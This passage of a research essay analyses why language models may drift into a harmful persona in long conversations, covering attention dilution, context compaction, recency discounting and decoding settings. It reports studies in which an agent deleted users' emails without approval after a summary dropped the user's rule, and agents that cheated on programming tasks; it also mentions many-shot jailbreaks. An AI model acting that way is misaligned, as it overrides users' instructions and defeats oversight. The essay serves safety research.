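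Another commenter doubted that truncation was the whole explanation, because they seemed to remember switches appearing sooner than the size of GPT-3's context window would suggest.

### Why attention dilutes evidence

Evidence can also lose its influence while it is still in the window. At each step, an attention head (one of many parallel units in a transformer layer) gives every visible token i a relevance score zᵢ and combines the information vᵢ that the tokens carry:

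$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A formula called softmax sets the weights, which always sum to one. The output is therefore a weighted average, and each new token takes some weight away from the others.

*LaPA²* (2025) defines attention dilution as the steady fall in the total attention weight on a fixed opening passage as the text grows. If all tokens have the same expected score, the passage's share of the weight equals its share of the tokens. A 500-token system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context) would then get 10% of the weight in a 5,000-token context and 0.05% in a million-token context.

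Trained heads give relevant tokens higher scores, which slows the dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) works out how much higher the scores have to be. If k relevant tokens out of n all score Δ above the rest, their combined share at the standard softmax setting is

$$\frac{k}{k+(n-k)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

If 100 relevant tokens each have an attention score 2.2 higher than every other token, they get half the attention weight in a 1,000-token context but only 0.09% in a million-token context. Keeping half the weight at a million tokens would take a gap of 9.2. The necessary gap grows with the logarithm of the context length, so a network can still give the relevant tokens enough weight in long contexts if it has learned large enough gaps in training.

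Researchers have also proposed changes to the formula. The same paper studies sparse attention, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so a fixed number of relevant tokens keep their share at any length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the context's length, which widens the gap between them as the context grows. It also considers narrowing the documents to a shortlist before applying attention.

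These remedies suit cases where the number of important tokens is fixed, as with a rule or a fact. Evidence for a good persona is spread over every reply, so the number of relevant tokens grows with the text. Even if attention falls only on the good replies, its output is still an average over them. That average can be the same for ten polite replies as for a thousand, although the thousand should move the log odds a hundred times as far.

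### A theorem about averaged evidence

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows what this averaging does to Bayesian updating in a simple statistical problem. For example, the task could be to estimate the long-run accident rate of each driver in a group from the number of accidents each had last year. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for numbers of independent events. Nobody knows how the rates are spread across the population, but all the counts together give evidence about it, just as all the replies in a conversation give evidence about a persona.

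Cannella and colleagues analyse a transformer trained on artificial datasets with exactly n counts each, one per driver. The network has no information about order, so its estimate for a driver depends only on that driver's count and the proportions of the different counts in the dataset. Duplicating the whole dataset therefore doesn't change the estimates. Because every training dataset had n counts, the network could treat n as a constant.

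Let f(x) be the probability that a candidate population gives to a count x. The likelihood of n counts is e raised to the power of n times their average log probability. On a longer dataset of m counts, the network averages over all m but still multiplies by n:

$$\exp\Big(n\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log f(x_i)\Big)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}f(x_i)\Big)^{n/m}$$

This is a fractional posterior with power n/m, where m is the length of the dataset. Doubling m halves the weight of each count, so the total evidence stops growing. Cannella and colleagues prove that the error exceeds that of the best possible estimate by at most about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a bound that used all the data would shrink towards 1/m.

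In one experiment, they trained a transformer on datasets of 512 counts and tested it on longer ones. The excess error kept falling for a while beyond 512 counts, then tended to level off. In another, they trained networks at several lengths on data from just two candidate populations, a setup close to the two-persona example. They compared each network's estimates on longer datasets with those of fractional posteriors of various powers, and a power of about n/m gave the closest match.

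If a network in the A/B example were trained on texts of ten outputs and behaved this way, its evidence for the good persona would never exceed ten bits. The harmful persona's probability would therefore never fall below 1/1025, as with a ten-output window. For the persona that misbehaves in 1% of its replies, training on texts of 100 replies would again leave its probability at 27%.

However, a slip reduces the evidence less under averaging than under truncation. If the good persona in the A/B example again slips once in a thousand outputs, a B is about 9 bits of evidence against it. With a ten-output window, a single B after a long run of A's reduces the evidence for the good persona from ten bits to about zero until the B leaves the window. With averaging and a training length of ten, one B among 100 outputs reduces it only from ten bits to nine.

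Applying this theorem to dialogue is an inference, because the network that Cannella and colleagues analyse differs from a language model. It has no positional encoding to mark where each token stands, no causal mask to prevent reading ahead, and no final softmax layer to turn scores into probabilities. A language model also trains on texts of many lengths and can learn to tell them apart. This fits Feder and Urbanke's suggestion that attention can count past events, because multiplying a proportion by the text's length gives a count.

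The theorem is most relevant to conversations much longer than those in training. A model with a million-token window may have trained on very few dialogues in which one speaker gives a thousand polite replies. None of these experiments measured whether the model's evidence saturates in such a dialogue.

### Measurements of long-context use

*FocuSFT* (2026) measured attention in a multi-turn agent run of 4,096 tokens. After standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of the attention from the model's response went to the content of the context. Much of the rest went to the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks, absorbing weight when no other token is especially relevant. A fine-tuning method designed to counter this dilution raised the content's share to 41.4%.

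This was one short sample, and attention weight is only a rough guide to influence, since weight on a sink may have little effect on the output. Still, sinks can make dilution worse. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink taking half the weight does more damage at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the other half is spread over far more text.

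The effect on behaviour depends on the task. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* tells developers to keep the active context small because "response quality degrades as a conversation grows". But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long research and programming tasks whether the software condensed the context at 160,000 tokens or let it grow to 380,000. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 with the 160,000-token limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more.

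The paper attributes the stable scores to the fact that agents on these tasks save their work in files and can reread whatever they need. It also cites a test of an agent built on GPT-5 that summarised its context and could not reread the original. That agent scored 70.5 on a benchmark of research questions but 0.1 on one whose answers depended on almost every line of the input. Computing the posterior over personas is more like the second benchmark, because every reply contributes a little evidence.

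### Summaries as loss of evidence

Most agent systems condense old text instead of simply deleting it, a process called compaction. When the context nears its limit, usually at 90–95% of the window, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far, then starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Products differ in what they keep. Anthropic's service can keep the most recent turns word for word. OpenAI's returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" but isn't meant for people to read, so an outsider can't check which evidence has survived. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another method, clearing old tool results and old blocks of the model's reasoning by rule. If a disguised persona gives itself away anywhere, its reasoning is a likely place, so clearing those blocks could remove some of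 the most informative text.

Summarizing a conversation can erase evidence about the assistant's persona. In the earlier example, 500 good replies added up to 5 nats of evidence for the good persona. A summary that lists the completed tasks without saying how the assistant behaved puts the log odds back near the prior. Even if the summary reports the 500 good replies, the evidence is preserved only if the model treats that one sentence as 5 nats. A single serious lapse is easier to report, so the summary may keep it and drop the good replies. But a summary may also omit the lapse, which helps the good persona.

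The available tests measure whether summaries keep explicit rules, which should be easier than preserving faint evidence of character. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into contexts of about 100,000 tokens or more. On average, the methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of conversation. In one collection of agent runs, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but the best open-weight method kept only 36% at 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length as the texts grew, so they left out more of the longer texts.

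Wang and colleagues also asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, which suggests that diluted attention alone hadn't made it miss the rule. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. When the user restated the rule straight after the summary, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

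The experiment shows that summaries can remove information that was keeping behaviour safe. It doesn't show the posterior moving towards a malicious speaker, because a well-meaning assistant that had lost the rule would delete the emails too.

Repeated summaries lose more information than a single one. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each new summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In these runs the agents began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules don't explain why they started.

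In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of the user's instructions. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the restrictions. For the same reason, summaries may also omit evidence about how the assistant has behaved.

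### Longer windows, repeated prompts and stored notes

Context windows are now long enough to make the simplest truncation argument much weaker. The models Salle and colleagues tested can read 400,000 to 1.05 million tokens. In Wang and colleagues' chat data, 100,000 tokens held about 257 exchanges, so a million would hold roughly 2,500. If a model used all of them correctly, the switching risk from the persona that misbehaves in 1% of its replies would fall below one in a trillion. The worst case for such a window would be a persona that misbehaves about once in 2,000 replies, with an expected wait of about 9,000 replies before a switch. Few conversations last that long, although some agent runs might. But a longer window doesn't solve dilution, and developers may still compact the context early to save money or maintain quality.

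Restoring the system prompt after every compaction preserves whatever evidence it provides for the good persona. If the prompt provides ten bits of evidence, it lowers the risk in the 100-reply example from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 280,000. But a disguised persona could have the same prompt, in which case the prompt is no evidence against it. Repeating the prompt also adds no new information, so an ideal predictor wouldn't count it again.

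Stored notes are more promising for explicit rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, record any lasting instruction in a separate list and add the list to the summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, it raised the share of answers that followed the user's instruction from about 54% to 93–96%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes a similar precaution in Inspect, the institute's testing software. When a memory tool is available, Inspect warns the model to save important content before compaction, which by default begins when the context window is 90% full.

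Saving the full conversation is not enough. Salle and colleagues wrote it to a file before each compaction and told the model where to find it. This did no better than ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. To preserve the evidence for a good persona, a note would have to record how the assistant had behaved over hundreds of replies, and the model would have to give that record the same weight as the replies.

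## Recent, frequent and well-placed evidence counting for too much

Even when every reply is still in the context window, a model can give some replies extra weight because of where they appear or how often they repeat a pattern. An ideal predictor that assumes a fixed persona would ignore where they appear.

### Why order should not matter

Suppose the persona never changes and each reply depends only on the persona and the question. The likelihood of the conversation is then a product with one factor per exchange, and a product is the same in any order. A bad reply lowers the log odds by the same amount whether it comes first or last. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering σ has the same probability:

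$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)})$$

The converse comes from a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Falck and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, a predictor whose sequences are exchangeable must predict as if it were using Bayes' rule to infer one fixed hidden variable. Their martingale tests check a weaker property that exchangeability implies. If a model's predictions depend on the order of the exchanges, it can't be doing exact inference about a fixed persona.

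Ordinary dialogue is only partly exchangeable, because an answer that refers to an earlier one can't come before it. A fair test has to shuffle self-contained exchanges and keep each question with its answer.

### Recent evidence

Early measurements of recency bias used GPT-3, which predates modern post-training. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version four short film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the new reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

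The same thing happened with factual questions. The model repeated the answer from the first of four examples 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and the answer from the fourth 16.1 points more often. Using 16 examples or a larger version of GPT-3 did not reliably remove the instability.

### Frequent evidence

Zhao and colleagues also found a majority bias. On the fact questions, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.

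With labels, it is harder to say how much of this is an error. If three of four examples are positive, a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over the share of positives would give the next label a two-thirds chance of being positive. The test reviews were evenly balanced, but nothing in the prompt indicated that. The effect of recency is harder to justify, because if the share of positives is fixed, one negative shouldn't outweigh three positives just because it comes last.

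The newer *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with an exact posterior. It gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias, one flip per turn, and asked them to predict the next flip after each one. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models often gave the more frequent side a probability close to 1 when the exact posterior was far more moderate. The question may explain part of this overconfidence, because a model asked to predict a flip may put nearly all its probability on the likelier side. The format of the evidence also mattered. When the same flips arrived in a single prompt, the smaller models sometimes gave visibly different predictions.

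A model that copies the frequencies in its context would usually favour the good persona. In the A/B example, after nine A's and one B, an ideal predictor is certain that the harmful persona is writing and gives another B a probability of one half. The copying model would give another B a probability of about one tenth. But the same bias would help a many-shot jailbreak, in which most of the example replies are harmful.

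### Well-placed evidence

Models can also favour an answer because of its place in a list. Samanta and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question several times, rotating the options through every position, so that this preference would cancel out. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tests 18 models that read both text and images, reordering answer options, images, passages of evidence and retrieved documents. It measures how often the answer changes after reordering, then subtracts how often it changes when the same prompt is repeated, so that ordinary randomness in the output isn't mistaken for sensitivity to order.

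Evidence in the middle of a long prompt may count for less than evidence at either end. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on this "lost-in-the-middle" effect. In a long conversation, most of the evidence for the good persona is in the middle.

A model can also be too slow to revise an early impression. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. The biased button never changes during a game, so every round should count equally.

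Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter to each model's choices. Some models were "forgetful" and gave too much weight to the latest rounds, while others were "stubborn" and gave too much to the first ones. In one game, button C came up red in the first two rounds. After all fifteen rounds, the exact posterior gave button A 44% and button C 29%. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, chose C and mentioned only two red results from it. With more reasoning, it tallied every round and chose A.

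Extended reasoning usually moved the memory parameter towards equal weighting. Across eight models, it also reduced the accuracy lost in the final choice by 10.9 percentage points. It only partly removed preferences for particular buttons, but differences in these preferences explained 3% of the variation in that loss, while differences in how decisively models used their accumulated evidence explained 63%. Model size, architecture and type of training together explained little of the variation in the memory parameter, so a larger model won't necessarily weight its evidence more evenly.

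### Fitted discounting of old evidence

Gupta and colleagues estimated how quickly models discount old coin flips. They gave the models 100 flips and recorded the predicted chance of heads as the sequence grew. They compared these predictions with those of a filter that keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. The filter applies Bayes' rule for a coin with an unchanging bias when γ is 1. A γ below 1 shrinks the weight of each past flip by the same proportion at every step, which is called exponential discounting.

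| Model | Fitted γ, base version | Fitted γ, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | not fitted |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | not fitted |

The total weight a filter gives to all the flips so far never exceeds that of 1/(1−γ) fresh flips, which is about 11 flips at γ = 0.91 and fewer than 1.5 at γ = 0.31. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but they have only three pairs of models, and γ rose in the Mistral pair.

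The coin in this experiment also changed, from 75% heads in the first 50 flips to 25% in the last 50, so some discounting of earlier flips was useful. The constant γ that tracks such a coin with the smallest average squared error is about 0.9. By that standard, the base Llama model, Phi-2 and the tuned Mistral discounted earlier flips by about the right amount, while the other five discounted them much too quickly.

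Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted a similar filter to small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models predicting die rolls and normally distributed numbers. They also found γ below 1 for every model, but the source again changed halfway through.

The two papers differ on whether attention explains the discounting. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attention a group of flips received and the accuracy of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, more attention to past rolls was associated with a closer match to the best-fitting discounted filter, with a correlation of −0.85 between attention and mismatch. That result comes from a single model and task, and the correlation may arise only because both quantities change as the sequence gets longer.

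### One bad reply after a hundred good ones

Zhang and colleagues' filter raises the old posterior to the power γ before each update. For two personas, this multiplies the old log odds by γ. If the new reply adds evidence d,

$$\ell_t=\gamma\,\ell_{t-1}+d_t$$

Suppose the two personas start out equally likely, γ is 0.9, and each good reply adds 0.5 nats for the good persona. The log odds rise towards

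$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5$$

and never exceed it, however long the good behaviour lasts. The harmful persona keeps a probability of at least 0.7%.

Suppose that after 100 good replies the model produces a bad one worth −6 nats. These amounts fit a harmful persona that misbehaves in about 39% of its replies and a good one that misbehaves in about one in a thousand. The log odds become 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5, so the model gives the harmful persona a probability of 82%. An ideal predictor's log odds would be 50 − 6 = 44, so it would still be almost certain of the good persona.

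If the same 101 replies had come in a different order, with the bad one before the 100 good ones, the discounted log odds would be back at almost 5 and the harmful persona's probability would be 0.7% instead of 82%.

The result is very sensitive to the amount of discounting:

| Share of old log odds kept per reply | Upper limit on log odds from good replies | Harmful persona's probability after one bad reply at that limit |
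|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 95% | 10 | 3% |
| 90% | 5 | 82% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 98% |

If the model keeps more than about 92% of its old log odds at each reply, a single bad reply after a long run of good ones can't make the harmful persona the more likely one. We can't use the fitted values for coin flips to determine which row applies to a conversation, because a reply contains far more text than a coin flip.

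If 90% of the log odds carries over at each reply, three more good replies would move them from −1.5 to −0.85, −0.27 and +0.26, putting the good persona narrowly ahead again. But in a rollout the model has to produce those replies itself. The harmful persona's probability is 82% before the first reply, 70% before the second and 57% before the third, so the chance of getting all three good replies is about 38%. If the model instead misbehaves in its next reply, the log odds fall to −7.35, and it then takes nine good replies in a row to put the good persona ahead.

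Discounting also keeps the risk above a fixed minimum, much as hard truncation does. Even after an endless run of good replies, the harmful persona contributes a risk of about 1 in 380 that the next reply is bad, so by the summed-risk test, bad behaviour eventually appears. But discounting also makes recovery easier, because old bad replies lose weight along with old good ones.

The effect of a bad reply depends on whether the prior fades along with older evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' filter it does, so even a strong preference for the good persona from post-training would eventually disappear. If the model discounts only the evidence and keeps a prior of 1,000 to 1 for the good persona, the same bad reply raises the harmful persona's probability to only about 0.5%.

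### When speakers do change

The strongest reply is that a model may be right to give old evidence less weight. Characters in fiction turn out to be villains, people lose their tempers, and a forum account can pass to someone else. If speakers in the training text sometimes change, old evidence is less informative about who is writing now, and even an ideal predictor should discount it.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation with switching in both directions, that before each reply a good speaker turns harmful with probability a and a harmful one turns good with probability b. If h is the harmful persona's probability after the latest reply, its probability for the next reply is

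$$h'=a+(1-a-b)\,h$$

Good replies can bring h close to zero, but the persona might change again, so the harmful persona's probability h′ is still at least the switching rate a, as long as a + b is at most 1.

With a and b both at 1% and the same evidence per reply as before, the harmful persona's predicted probability settles at about 2.5% after a long run of good replies. The chance that the next reply is a bad one from this persona is about 1%, close to the switching rate. If a is 1 in 10,000, that chance settles near 1 in 10,000.

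The convergence argument fails here, even though the predictor makes no mistakes, because it wrongly assumes that personas are fixed. The risk of a switch to the harmful persona never falls below a fixed positive level, so a switch eventually becomes certain. If b is above zero, the model can also switch back, and the harmful persona's long-run share is again a/(a+b).

A strong reaction to one bad reply can also be correct. If the switching rate a is 1%, a bad reply after a long good run raises the harmful persona's probability to 91%, more than in the discounting example. If a is 1 in 10,000, the probability rises to only 9%. The bad reply is about equally likely to be a slip or a sign that the speaker has changed when a is about equal to the rate at which good speakers slip, roughly 1 in 1,000 in this example.

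Feder and Urbanke's networks lend this reply some support. They were trained only on unchanging sources, and they kept relying on old evidence long after a source changed. How much a network forgets therefore seems to depend on how changeable its training sources were.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the floor exists only if the predictor assigns no probability to speakers who never change. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to a good speaker who never changes and to one who has a 1% chance of turning harmful at each reply. After 500 good replies, the probability of the changeable speaker is only about 0.7%. A predictor that allows for some permanently good speakers therefore keeps getting safer as the good behaviour continues.

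Second, heavy discounting is justified only if speakers change persona often. When a and b are equal and the two personas are about equally likely, exact inference keeps a share of roughly 1 − 2a of the old log odds. To keep only 90%, speakers would have to change at one reply in twenty. The exact rule's discount rate also varies with the odds. It is low near even odds, but the rule prevents the log odds from exceeding ln((1−a)/a) before the next reply, a limit of about 2.9 when a is 5%.

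### Experiments that could tell the difference

We can't tell from the discounts fitted to changing coins and dice whether a model is biased towards recent evidence or has correctly inferred that the source changes, because it would forget older evidence in either case. Researchers could repeat the fits with a source that stays fixed and see whether γ rises towards 1. They could then vary how often the source changes. A model that correctly infers the rate of change should forget more when changes are common, while one with a fixed recency bias would forget about as much as before.

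The button game removes most of the ambiguity, because its instructions describe one biased button per game. Forgetful and stubborn models both make errors there, and the possibility that a speaker has changed doesn't justify relying too heavily on the first rounds. *BayesBench* has a task closer to personas, in which a model infers which of four fixed user types is rating films, and the exact posterior is known. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably predict the user's rating of one held-out film any better. The films always came in the same order. Since the ratings are independent once the type is known, order shouldn't affect the inferred type, and researchers could test this by shuffling the films.

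*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) defines a measure for such a test, called exchangeability error. It is the largest change in the probability a model predicts for any event when two observations swap places (the total variation distance between the two predictions). The error is zero for an exact predictor when the cause is fixed.

A good test also needs a case where order should matter. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes one task where it shouldn't and one where it should. In the first, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each trial was independent. In the second, they chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. The researchers tried 50 random orders of the earlier trials for each prediction. Models fine-tuned on human choices gave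 almost the same predictions in every order for the first task but not for the second, as they should. So models can learn when order matters, at least when they are trained on the tasks being tested.

Overall prediction scores are a poor substitute for these tests. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not directly penalise a model for how it would respond to the same evidence in another order.

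A direct test of recency bias in personas would give a model 101 self-contained answers from one author, 100 good and one bad, with the bad answer first in one version and last in the other. Some prompts would present the answers as a conversation in its original order, and others would explain that someone had shuffled them. A model that infers correctly could predict differently for the two versions when the answers are in their original order, because the speaker may have changed during the conversation, but not when they are shuffled. A model with a recency bias would predict differently in both cases.

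However, the explanation might have little effect on a model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues found that stating a coin's bias had little effect on base models, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80%, while example flips changed their predictions much more. The prompts might therefore need several complete examples of shuffled answers from speakers who never change.

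## Decoding settings that change what gets sampled

Even a model with perfect predictions can produce text with the wrong frequencies, because the decoding method, the rule for drawing each token from the model's probabilities, often adjusts those probabilities first. The ideal argument assumes no adjustment.

### Four decoding methods

Let P(x) be the model's probability for token x, given the text so far. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

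$$P_T(x)=\frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y P(y)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature T of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and higher ones even out the differences.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set V of most probable tokens that satisfies

$$\sum_{x\in V}P(x)\ge p$$

With either method, the software gives every token outside V a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

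$$P'(x)=\frac{P(x)}{\sum_{y\in V}P(y)}\quad\text{for } x\in V$$

Greedy decoding involves no chance at all. It always takes the most probable token,

$$x_t=\arg\max_x P(x)$$

which is the same as top-k with k = 1, or temperature sampling as T approaches zero.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because text sampled from GPT-2's unadjusted probabilities was often incoherent. The paper attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that were individually improbable but together sampled too often.

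### How a 1% risk changes

Suppose a harmful continuation depends on one token with a probability of 1%, and a single harmless token has the other 99%. At a temperature of 1.5, the harmful token's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.01^{1/1.5}}{0.01^{1/1.5}+0.99^{1/1.5}}=\frac{0.046}{0.046+0.993}\approx 4.5\%$$

The table also shows how each setting affects the A/B example, assuming the predictor updates exactly on the sampled text.

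| Setting | A 1% harmful token becomes | A/B rollouts that never switch |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 4.5% | 27% |
| Temperature 1 (faithful) | 1% | 50% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0% | 53% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% | 85% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Nucleus sampling barely changes the A/B result because most switches happen early, when B is still too probable to cut. With p at 0.95, a switch becomes impossible after four A's, because the probability of another A is then 97% and the nucleus contains only A. For the same reason, nucleus sampling can remove the small constant risks that forgetting and discounting leave. A predictor that sees only its last ten outputs never gets its risk of a switch below 1 in 2,050, but nucleus sampling at this setting would reduce that remaining risk to zero.

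This protection depends on how the risk is divided among tokens. If a harmful reply requires two unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 10% against 90% for the alternative, its total probability is again 1%. The likelier token is below 95% both times, so the nucleus keeps both options and the risk doesn't change.

Low temperature can also make a harmful reply more likely. Suppose the good persona has a probability of 80% and fifty equally likely ways to begin its reply, while the harmful persona has a probability of 20% and always begins with the same word. Each good opening then has a probability of 1.6%, compared with 20% for the harmful one. At a temperature of 0.5, the harmful opening's probability rises to 76%, and greedy decoding selects it every time. A temperature of 1.5 lowers it to about 10%.

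The same thing happens when the context already favours harm, as after a successful jailbreak. If a harmful token has a probability of 60% and there is only one alternative, its probability rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 100% under greedy decoding. Low temperature makes switching to harmful behaviour and recovering from it rarer when each is the less likely option, so a harmful spell may start less often but last longer.

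### Confidence that greedy decoding did not earn

In the A/B example, A always has a probability of at least 3/4, so greedy decoding outputs only A's. The predictor updates on them as it would on text from any other source, and after ten A's it gives the good persona a probability above 99.9%. But greedy decoding would have produced the same ten A's whether the harmful persona's prior was 10% or 90%, so they are no evidence about that prior.

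Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a related error, which they call self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model has learned from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model has to choose without that knowledge, it picks a box at random, then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and becomes certain that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which leave its beliefs about the hidden cause unchanged:

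$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)$$

Here θ is the location of the prize, and do(a) means that the model itself chose action a. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

The prize is in one box or the other whatever the model predicts, but a persona may be different, because there may be no fact about who is writing beyond the text and the network's response to it. If the context alone determines behaviour, the greedy A's make later text safer, as a prompt full of good examples would, even though they were bound to appear. A developer who generated ten A's greedily and then switched to ordinary sampling would have a 1 in 1,025 chance of ever seeing a B, compared with 1 in 2 from an empty context.

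An outside auditor wants to know how the model behaves in new conversations and at other settings. In the A/B example, the auditor can learn almost nothing about this from greedy output, since A comes first for any prior on the harmful persona below 100%. Sampling reveals much more. If that prior were 10%, 100 fresh conversations sampled at a temperature of 1 would all begin with A only 0.6% of the time. One long sampled conversation is a much weaker test, because it would contain no B's about 90% of the time.

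One practical example comes from unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that seemed to have lost that knowledge under greedy decoding, this time sampling several answers to each question. The paper's measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples, and it rose sharply with k for almost all the unlearning methods. The paper also found that sampling one sensitive token could make the model much more confident about the tokens that followed, much as a single B makes the harmful persona certain.

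One of their examples needs some caution. Asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, three unlearned models gave irrelevant answers under greedy decoding, but each produced the right number, 669, at least once in 64 samples. So did a retrained comparison model. Such a model has normally never seen the material, so some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. Greedy tests still ranked the unlearning methods in mostly the same order as the sampled tests.

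Refusals of harmful requests vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends temperature 0 for safety-critical uses, which is reasonable for a developer who controls the setting. But an auditor who tests only at temperature 0 would underestimate the risk for users who sample at a higher temperature or keep resubmitting a refused request.

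### Sharpening a mixture

Lowering the temperature of a mixture of personas is different from lowering the temperature of each persona and then mixing them. In the A/B example, changing the temperature has no effect on either persona on its own, because a certain output stays certain and equal probabilities stay equal. Adjusting each persona before mixing therefore leaves the probability of B as the first output at 25%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the mixture itself lowers that probability to 10%.

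At low temperature, the model picks the likeliest token at each step by a kind of vote among all the personas, so the rollout is not just a more predictable version of what one persona, chosen at the start, would write. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers on chess games by human players with ratings up to a fixed limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, better than any player in their training data, because the vote removed mistakes that the players did not share. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data. By the same reasoning, low temperature could suppress harmful lines that few personas would write, but not lines that most of them would.

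Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts gives a third result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this is not equivalent to lowering the temperature token by token. If α = 1/T, the two distributions over a text **x** are

$$P_{\text{whole}}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{P(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}}{Z},\qquad P_{\text{token}}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{P(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

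*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that whole-text sharpening rescales probabilities once, by a constant Z, while temperature sampling rescales them at every step by an amount that depends on the text so far.

The difference is large even for ten outputs of the A/B example with α = 2:

| Method | Chance of ten A's |
|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 50.05% |
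| Sharpen each persona, then mix | 50.05% |
| Sharpen the mixture at each token | 85% |
| Sharpen whole texts | 99.9% |

Whole-text sharpening almost eliminates the harmful persona because that persona's probability is spread over 1,024 texts, while the good persona's is all on one. Real personas might differ in the opposite direction. If a harmful persona repeated a stock insult and a good one varied its replies, whole-text sharpening would favor the harmful one.

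### Repetition loops

Text sampled at low temperature can also get stuck repeating itself, which is neither convergence on a good persona nor a switch to a harmful one. In the comments under her post, Nardo cited endless repetition of one word as another example of an approximately absorbing state.

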